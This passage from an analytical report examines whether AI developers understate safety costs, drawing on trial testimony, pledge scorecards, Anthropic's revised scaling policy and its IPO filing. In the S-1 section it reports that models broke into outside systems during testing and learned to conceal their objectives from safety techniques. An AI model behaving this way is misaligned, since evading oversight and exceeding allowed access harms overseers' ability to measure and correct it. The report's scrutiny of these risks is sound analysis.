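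Toner and McCauley knew first-hand that the board had lost confidence in Altman. Their knowledge of how he handled safety reviews was much less direct, because part of it came from his executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, confirmed at the trial that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". McCauley recalled an email from Sutskever that described dozens of pages of examples. Toner said in 2024 that executives gave the board evidence of Altman lying.

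If Murati told Sutskever about the legal department, Sutskever told the board, and McCauley later told the court, then their three accounts all come from one witness's observation. McCauley's apparent confusion about India suggests that her account is secondhand. The reports also leave unclear whether Altman ever made the claim to the board itself.

Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. A board that doesn't learn of a release in advance receives no estimate of its safety costs. Keeping directors uninformed is a serious failure of governance, but it is lowballing only if someone withholds a known cost to get a decision from them, and nobody seems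 to have asked these directors for a decision.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that the company became more focused on products and closed both of its teams for long-term safety. She said about half of her own team left instead of taking other jobs there. Her testimony is direct evidence that OpenAI reduced the staff for one kind of safety work, much as it had left the Superalignment team short of compute, but it is little evidence about whether anyone misstated how many staff the work needed. Campbell is more credible because some of her testimony hurt Musk's side, which had called her. She told the court that xAI, Musk's own AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

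### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman rejected the accusations of dishonesty and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", Ortutay and O'Brien reported. When Molo asked him in cross-examination whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). These general denials do not include another account of what he told Murati or where he got the idea that the lawyers had exempted the model.

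Murati's own testimony helps Altman more. She called her criticism "completely management related" and said she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her. In 2023 she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal. Her support would be odd if she believed he was lying in order to release dangerous models.

But Murati also said she feared the company would fall apart without Altman, which would explain her support whatever she thought of his honesty. In 2023 she had reportedly told staff that she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) attributes the remark to an article in The Atlantic. Sutskever similarly said he backed Altman's return to save the company from destruction.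 He did not say his memo had been wrong. Murati now runs a competing AI company, so she may gain from OpenAI's embarrassment, though a witness who wanted to harm Altman would probably not have described her complaints as being about management.

On May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal.

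Musk's claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment; Altman's honesty about safety reviews was not among them. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from offering evidence on AI safety, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). She also refused to let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. The verdict therefore neither supports nor weakens Murati's account. Jurors could have believed all of her testimony and still found that Musk missed the deadline.

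### Shorter testing

Other reports suggest that OpenAI kept its safety tests but shortened them. After the company released GPT-4o in May 2024, a former employee told The Washington Post that the safety work was "rushed and not very solid" and was done to meet a shipping date. An anonymous employee told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. Warren and Trahan cited the former employee's complaint in their letter and asked whether OpenAI had since changed its process.

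If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI set the release date first and fitted the tests into the time that remained. The company stood to gain from an earlier release, but managers may have told the board that they were cutting the tests short. Neither the testing team's estimate nor a record of what managers told the board has become public.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its models from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, that "our safety practices continue to be really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing were not "very fair". The spokesperson did not say how long the tests took.

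Testing can become much faster without becoming less thorough. Suppose a developer runs 40 tests one after another and each takes two days, for a total of 80 days. If it automates them and runs ten at a time, it finishes in eight days and uses the same number of chip-hours. It could also finish in eight days by running only four of the tests, which would remove 90 percent of the testing. A headline saying that testing time fell from months to days would fit both cases, but the number of completed tests would distinguish them.

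Some safety work is harder to speed up. People who attack a model to find its faults need time to learn how it behaves, so ten of them working for a week may miss what one would find in ten weeks. A sharp fall in the calendar time spent on testing is therefore more concerning if a developer relies heavily on human testers than if most of its tests are automatic.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. It told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one. As in the claim Murati described, OpenAI was calling a safety step unnecessary. But its statement is poor evidence of deceit, because it relied on a questionable definition that OpenAI gave publicly and anyone could dispute. Critics could point out that the company was advertising large improvements over GPT-4o in coding,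 or that it had called an earlier product, Deep Research, a frontier model. The statement also concerned the publication of a report, and OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish.

A former employee gave Obsolete a more ordinary explanation for such gaps, writing that information about safety procedures was so "siloed" that "I could never really tell what we had promised". If so, managers could have unintentionally given OpenAI's board incomplete information, as Boeing's pilots did with their regulator before November 2016.

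### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He argued that releasing systems and fixing the problems afterwards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces these passages.

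OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had also paused training in August 2026, so it sometimes accepts a delay. Robinson alleges, roughly, that its practices are falling behind the risks, which could be true even if they improve every year.

Robinson's published criticism offers little support for any of the four tests except the motive for gain. He does not identify an approver who received a false estimate, or a manager who knew a higher one. If anything, his criticism suggests sincere error, because he blamed a culture of optimism in which people assume problems will get solved. People in such a culture would underestimate safety work without lying. Robinson could provide much better evidence by comparing the time his colleagues requested for each of the 12 launches with the time they received and with what the board heard.

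### How much weight each kind of evidence deserves

Murati's sworn account of two conversations is hard to dismiss, because lying under oath is a crime and the other side's lawyers can question the witness. But a witness under oath could still misremember, and Murati's testimony about Altman's state of mind is her belief, not knowledge. She also answered only the lawyers' questions, which were about a charity's mission. The Boeing pilot's message was better evidence of knowledge, because he wrote it on the day he discovered the problem and was not trying to persuade a court.

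Unnamed sources deserve less weight than named ones, because readers cannot judge what they saw or whether they hold a grudge. Several of them may also be repeating the same rumour. A careful newspaper can check some of this, and anonymity lets people speak while they still work at the company. OpenAI employees had reason to want that protection. Until May 2024, former employees who criticised the company risked losing equity they had already earned. In October 2026 OpenAI defended dismissing safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust", while the researchers said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). Silence from other employees is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

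People who resign in public risk their reputations and careers on what they say, so they are unlikely to invent claims outright. But nobody cross-examines them, and they usually give an overall judgement instead of dates and figures. They are also an unrepresentative group, because satisfied employees rarely write publicly about why they stay.

An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, overstated what resignations from OpenAI show. It argued that people who think AI could be deadly would give up perhaps their best chance to make it safer only if OpenAI had really abandoned its commitment to safety work. But Leike, one of its examples, went to work for Anthropic, where he could still work on AI safety. A resignation shows that someone expected to do more good, or to be happier, elsewhere. That is a reason to take the complaint seriously, but it is not evidence of what the company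 told its approvers.

### One company's record

Nearly all of this evidence concerns OpenAI, largely because a failed attempt to fire its chief executive and a lawsuit by one of its founders exposed its internal disputes. If five developers were equally likely to make false claims about safety reviews, but a court questioned executives from only one of them, that company would look uniquely dishonest. The testimony therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI is less honest than other developers, and Campbell's opinion of xAI suggests that the most exposed company may not be the worst.

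Even for OpenAI, the record does not show how common false claims were. Murati described one claim about one model. That claim may have been an isolated mistake if managers made similar ones before one release in twenty, but one release in three would suggest a practice. Estimating the rate would require the safety board's records for every release, including those nobody complained about.

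## Scorecards of safety pledges across companies

Courts and reporters have scrutinized OpenAI more than its rivals, but most large AI developers have made public safety pledges, and several outside groups score how well they keep them. These scorecards let readers compare companies, though they mostly measure whether a company did what it promised rather than whether it was honest about the cost of safety work.

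### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to attack their own models to find faults, to report what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run a copy of the model.

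Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the original text, and searched for evidence in documents each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what was described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They disagreed on 117, nearly a quarter, which the whole team settled by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so the disagreement rate is also a rough measure of how vague the pledges were.

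The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 76.7 percent. Meta scored 66.7 percent and Apple came last with 13.3 percent. xAI never signed. The signatories did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven of them scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but only 17 percent fits the company scores it reports.)

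These figures measure public disclosure, so companies get no credit for work they didn't disclose. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish evidence. A company that did everything it promised but publicly documented only 16 of the 30 items would score 53 percent. The scores for securing model weights are probably the least reliable, since companies have good reason to keep their defences secret from thieves. Meta's zero on weight security is also less alarming than it looks, because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time.

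Other features of the scoring raised the results. Companies that make no audio or images could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Without the four indicators on labelling, the average would fall to about 47 percent. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

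The companies also kept many of their pledges. All 16 published what their models can do, and all but Apple listed uses they considered inappropriate. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models, and both tested for every kind of risk the commitments named. Google made safety assessments part of its preparations for product launches. Some of this might have happened anyway, since a company that sells a model wants customers to know what it can do. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories report what they changed because of a pledge.

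None of the 30 indicators measures how much money, compute or staff a company devoted to safety. The closest is whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to name such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources, authority or both. Only Google and the start-up Inflection earned it, both by showing what their teams had the power to do. OpenAI, which scored highest overall, did not. The rubric also gives equal weight to tasks that differ greatly in cost. Joining an information-sharing forum earns as much as running a programme to detect spies among the staff. A score of 83 percent therefore does not show how close a company came to spending what its safety work required.

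### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework explains how a developer will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies joined later.

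When the deadline passed, The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the 16 had fallen short, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Under its strict standard, a company failed if it missed any part of the promise. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later published a more favourable count. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 20 signatories and twelve companies with published policies, including Google DeepMind and Meta.

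The most recent check, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers seven of the signatories. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had each published a framework, while Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai had not. Meta and xAI, which The Midas Project had criticised 16 months earlier, had therefore kept the central part of their promise.

It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks, because the evidence comes largely from the companies themselves. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had fully implemented its framework, but the institute described the work as "in progress" in the sheet it gave its graders. OpenAI said its implementation was still in progress, while Anthropic and Meta chose the category in between, "substantially implemented". A company that judges itself strictly will look worse on such a scale than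 one that judges itself leniently.

A company may also have to do little to comply with its framework. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. xAI published a framework as promised, but if the reviewers are right, it could find a dangerous ability in a model, release the model on schedule and still comply with the framework.

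### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. For each company, the institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

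The table sets the results beside those of the two other scorecards.

| Company | White House commitments met, 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80.0% | Published | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83.3% | Published | C |
| Google DeepMind | 76.7% (as Google) | Published | C |
| Meta | 66.7% | Published | D+ |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | Not published | D− |
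| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | Did not sign | D− |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Not published | F |

The rankings are similar, but this is weak confirmation, because both the index and the White House study reward companies for publishing a lot.

The reviewers credited Google DeepMind with strong watermarking and with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of its models. They could not tell which body, if any, could stop a release against the wishes of the company's executives. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth. It had published a more detailed framework, and it paid outsiders to report faults that could lead to catastrophe. It had promised but not yet published a description of how its models should behave. xAI fell from fourth place to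 seventh. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and for the first time xAI did not answer the institute's survey.

That survey asked how many full-time technical staff work mainly on safety research, which bears directly on safety costs. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but not the teams' sizes. The survey also asked for the longest continuous access an outside tester had to a model before its release, and two companies answered more than two weeks. Neither answer shows how long the testers had said they needed.

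The institute is not a neutral judge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the index penalises companies that release their model weights and leave safety controls to customers. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that it cannot assess some important spending, such as on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

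Its most important finding on cost is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Anthropic has explained its decision in the most detail.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, each with stricter safeguards than the last. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

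Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix lists when the company will still hold back a model capable of greatly speeding up AI research:

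- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

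These conditions don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in such a race.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with several new duties. It must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, which it says are "not hard commitments". Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report on its models and explain why it believes their benefits justify the risks. Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has power over the board's membership, must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks that other developers are already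 creating.

Anthropic also kept some of its earlier promises in full. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards of its third level, ASL-3, although it was not certain that its models were dangerous enough to require them. The new policy requires it to maintain or improve those protections whatever its rivals do. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February and lists version 3.4, from July 2026, as the latest.

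### Did Anthropic misjudge the cost?

The revision may mean that Anthropic underestimated in 2023 how hard it would be to act alone. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its post announcing the change that the safeguards for higher levels might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

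Testing also took longer than Anthropic had allowed for. The company had expected to know when a model crossed a threshold, but its quick tests for biological risk stopped giving clear results. It supported a long laboratory trial, but found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. As early as October 2024, it had lengthened one of the intervals that triggered a full assessment from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic disclosed these problems itself, and they suggest that it genuinely underestimated how much time safety work takes.

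But the same post undermines this reading for the most expensive safeguards. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that some of them would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. If that accurately describes its thinking in 2023, Anthropic did not expect the cost to be low, but was too optimistic about who would share it. It describes the costs to the company of ASL-3, the only higher level it has put in place, as "reasonable", but gives no figure.

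The other reading is that competition made Anthropic less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, describing a "collective action problem" in which a careful developer pauses, careless ones overtake it, and the world ends up less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so no expensive pause had forced it to act.

The appendix helps test the two readings against each other. Suppose a safeguard needs 200 engineers for a year, whether Anthropic is a year ahead of its rivals or a week behind. If the company had dropped its promise to delay because the safeguard turned out to need 200 engineers instead of 50, it would have had reason to drop it in both situations. Instead, it kept the promise for when it is clearly ahead and dropped it for when a careless rival is close. Those situations differ in how much ground Anthropic would lose by delaying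 and how much safety the delay would add.

Competition therefore explains the loss of the unconditional pause better than a misjudged budget does. It also fits the weakening of similar promises by three other developers, some of which cited competitors too. The four companies could have misjudged costs independently, but they were all competing with one another.

It may still be unfair to call Anthropic "less willing to pay". A company can value safety as much as before and refuse to pause because it believes a pause would no longer achieve much. But that argument also suits a business that would lose customers by pausing, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company believes it. The clearest test would be whether Anthropic paused when it had an undisputed lead, since its reason for not pausing would then disappear.

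On the public evidence, neither reading amounts to lowballing. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined in 2023, so it gave no estimate of their cost. An internal forecast from that year would change this conclusion only if it conflicted with something the company told its investors or another approver.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, though reports from December name SpaceX in place of xAI. The accord is one page long and calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes these as internal controls,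 internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Companies face no penalties for missing its deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

There were no deadlines until the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team that monitors the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board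 reviews.

The accord's dates are an improvement on the 2023 commitments, because anyone will be able to check in January whether Meta or Google has hired an auditor. But the published accounts of the accord include no figures for staff, compute or testing time, such as a minimum size for the monitoring team or the number of weeks an auditor must have with a model before its release. The January standards could still add such numbers.

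External auditors could help detect whether companies deliberately understate safety costs, depending on what the companies let them see. An auditor who only confirms that a company has a testing procedure would learn nothing about its cost, but one who could compare the testing plan that the board approved with the tests that the company ran would have evidence that outsiders have so far lacked. The audited compute accounts that some have proposed would provide more evidence of this kind.

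### Broken pledges and vague ones

Across these scorecards, companies have tended to keep pledges that cost little and to drop or neglect those that could cost a lot. All 16 signatories of the White House commitments joined a forum for sharing information, but only Anthropic reported a programme against insider threats. Most of the largest developers published a safety framework, but four of them later weakened their promises to pause. Secrecy may explain some of this pattern, since companies publicise low-cost measures such as joining a forum more readily than their security arrangements. Still, the pattern suggests that cost strongly influences which pledges last.

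A broken pledge is evidence of deliberately understated costs only if the company also told an approver that the safety work would be cheap.

Governments could be such approvers, because a government that accepts a voluntary pledge instead of passing a law is trusting companies to bear the cost without being forced to. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues. A company would be lowballing if it assured officials that it could meet a pledge on its own while its internal plans showed that it could not afford to. A broken pledge would be a good reason to look for such plans. No case of this kind of lowballing has come to light. Anthropic says it had always hoped that governments would step in.

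Vague pledges are even less informative, because a company can decide what they cost after making them. Suppose an engineer costs $500,000 a year. A company that promises to form a safety monitoring team can appoint two people for $1 million or 200 people for $100 million, and it has kept its word either way. If it told its board the pledge would cost $1 million, it can make that estimate come true by appointing only two people, even if its own researchers had said the job needed 200. Google DeepMind has similar freedom under its framework, where a single phone call might be enough to meet one commitment. If a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not dealt with, Google DeepMind writes, "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" where this would help safety.

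Anthropic openly described this temptation, writing that it could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have gone against the spirit of the policy. Easier definitions would probably have improved its score for keeping promises without making its models any safer. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute was also ambiguous, but because it included a number, people could argue about whether the company had kept it.

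More precise pledges have drawbacks too. Anthropic committed to a three-month testing interval, which the company says made testing worse. A developer could avoid this by stating the result it promises and the staff, compute and time it expects to need, and publishing its reasons whenever it revises either. If it later told an investor that the same work needed half as many people, there would be two figures to compare.

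## What investors have been told about the cost of safety

Most of what AI developers tell investors is confidential. But a company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first file a public registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19 after a sale that raised $81 billion. In an interview published before the filing, Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

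### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic says in the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Anthropic warned investors that these duties may conflict with its financial performance. It also warned that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

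Anthropic told investors that it had delayed a new model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by more than a month to protect model weights from theft. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) noted that Anthropic did not say when this happened, which model it affected or whether it changed any launch date. Anthropic also told investors that after its models broke into outside systems during testing, it had suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training, but it did not say what either step cost.

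AP, EconoTimes and Radar Digital reported no dollar figure for safety spending in the filing. The only safety cost they quantified was the delay. The filing probably contains no dollar figure, since a company that markets itself on safety would have little reason to hide one, and financial reporters would have been unlikely to ignore it.

A five-week delay could cost Anthropic almost nothing or billions of dollars. Its revenue grew by about 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, and would reach about $24 billion in the fourth at the same rate. If the delay pushed all of that growth back by five weeks, fourth-quarter revenue would be roughly $3 billion, or about 13 percent, lower. That is an extreme assumption, since most of the growth comes from models already on sale. If engineers made up the lost time and the launch date didn't change, the delay would cost no revenue. The warning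 that safety measures may "affect" revenue growth is true in both cases.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about the possibility that its safety work will fail. It warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). It conceded that its safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour are incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented" (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

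Such warnings imply that safety will probably become more expensive. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent sure of catching a hidden fault. If each test independently has a 50 percent chance of finding it, the developer needs five tests. If the model learns to hide the fault and each test's chance falls to 25 percent, the developer needs 11. Even an investor who reads the warnings closely can't infer from them what safety costs now or how fast the cost will rise.

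Anthropic offered investors some reassurance that it would not slow down alone. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI companies to slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that Anthropic would admit independent evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This matches the company's decision in February to drop its unconditional promise to pause. Mowshowitz also took the core business plan to be using AI to improve AI, which Anthropic claimed it must achieve or lose to its rivals. If so, investors also learned that a long pause by Anthropic alone could be ruinous.

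Anthropic's public shareholders have little say after they buy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders as a whole. A shareholder who dislikes the safety budget can sell but cannot expect to vote it down. Anthropic's written statements before the sale therefore matter more than they would at a company whose owners approve a new plan every year.

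### Two readings of the filing

Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic closely, thought the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", as well as the danger itself. In his view, it wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, investors would have expected Anthropic to give up less for safety than it privately intended to. That would be the closest thing to deliberately understating the cost of safety in the public record of what developers tell investors.

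The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's IPO filing seems to be evidence against deliberate understatement. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, or 28 percent. She counted 38 pages out of more than 250, at most 15 percent, in the 2026 prospectus of SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti 2026) puts Anthropic's share at about 30 percent of the words.

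But Anthropic could describe at length what a rogue model might do and still leave investors thinking that safety is cheap, because a list of dangers doesn't show what it costs to prevent them. Many of the 93 pages are also about other matters, such as a dispute with the Pentagon, opposition to data centres and the loss of key staff.

The comparison with SpaceX is even weaker. AI is only part of SpaceX's business, which also includes rocket launches and satellite internet, and the page counts don't show whether it stated a cost for xAI's safety work. A short discussion of that cost isn't necessarily misleading, because xAI may spend little on safety, in which case SpaceX could honestly say little about the expense.

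Chakravorti, a business school dean, had a different objection to the filing: it covers how AI could hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not how Anthropic's products could hurt everyone else. One of his examples is close to a safety cost. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI only once, he wrote, although customers need staff with the time and authority to check what a model does. Buyers who ignore the cost of checking overestimate how much the model saves them. That is a fair criticism of how companies sell AI, but customers pay for the checking, so it is not part of Anthropic's safety budget.

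Mowshowitz is probably right about the tone of the filing. But to show that Anthropic understated a cost, he would need evidence that it privately expected to spend or delay more than it implied. The filing did warn that safety could slow the company down, and it gave a real example. Before the sale, Amodei (2026) had also said publicly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that Anthropic tried to put "prudence over profit" and had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks. He gave no number, so an investor could read the phrase as 5 percent or 40 percent.

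### A delay announced after the sale

On November 30, eleven days after trading began, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company also moved more than 100 staff to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*) and postponed some product launches (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

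Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

This may be the same delay that Anthropic had described to investors. Both accounts describe a delay to pretraining meant to protect model weights, and six weeks fits "more than a month". If so, investors knew about the main cost before they bought, though perhaps not about the transferred staff or the postponed launches. But it may be a second delay, because Anthropic described the first in October as already done, whereas Amodei wrote of a recent decision to move a training run from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's passage, which does not mention the prospectus.

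If there were two delays, the date of the second decision is crucial. A company that decides on a costly delay before selling shares, but discloses it only afterwards, has withheld a known safety cost from investors, while one that decides after the sale has only changed its plans. Large training runs need chips reserved well in advance, so the reservations would probably show when Anthropic stopped planning for November.

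The timing of the delay, so soon after the sale, is only weak evidence against Anthropic on its own, because the company had given investors no schedule that the delay could contradict and had warned them about delays of just this kind. Amodei did remove one innocent explanation for the change of plan when he said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it.

The announcement may even have exaggerated the cost of the delay. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case the delay would cost the company little and still make it look responsible. Another replied that the company was taking other costly steps, including moving researchers from improving models to safety work. Both could be right, since the company could have fewer researchers improving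 models even if the delay didn't hold up its training.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He gave no amount, though any of those decisions could have supplied a figure for the cost of safety.

### Earlier appeals to funders

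Before 2026 AI developers raised their money privately, from donors and professional investors. Three of those appeals are partly public.

In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million over three years for general support, so OpenAI did not have to spend the money on safety. Open Philanthropy explained that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which included a seat on the board, rather than simply from the money. It published no estimate of what making AI safe would cost, but the explanation was its own, so the omission is not evidence of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI would in any case have had more reason to overstate the cost than to understate it to a donor so concerned about safety.

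After OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", that they might lose all of it, and that the company's mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The warning gave no figure for safety work, but it was almost the opposite of understating the cost, because an investor who took it literally would have accepted any safety cost up to the whole investment. Many investors presumably did not take it literally, and in their case the warning would have given OpenAI legal cover without changing what they expected.

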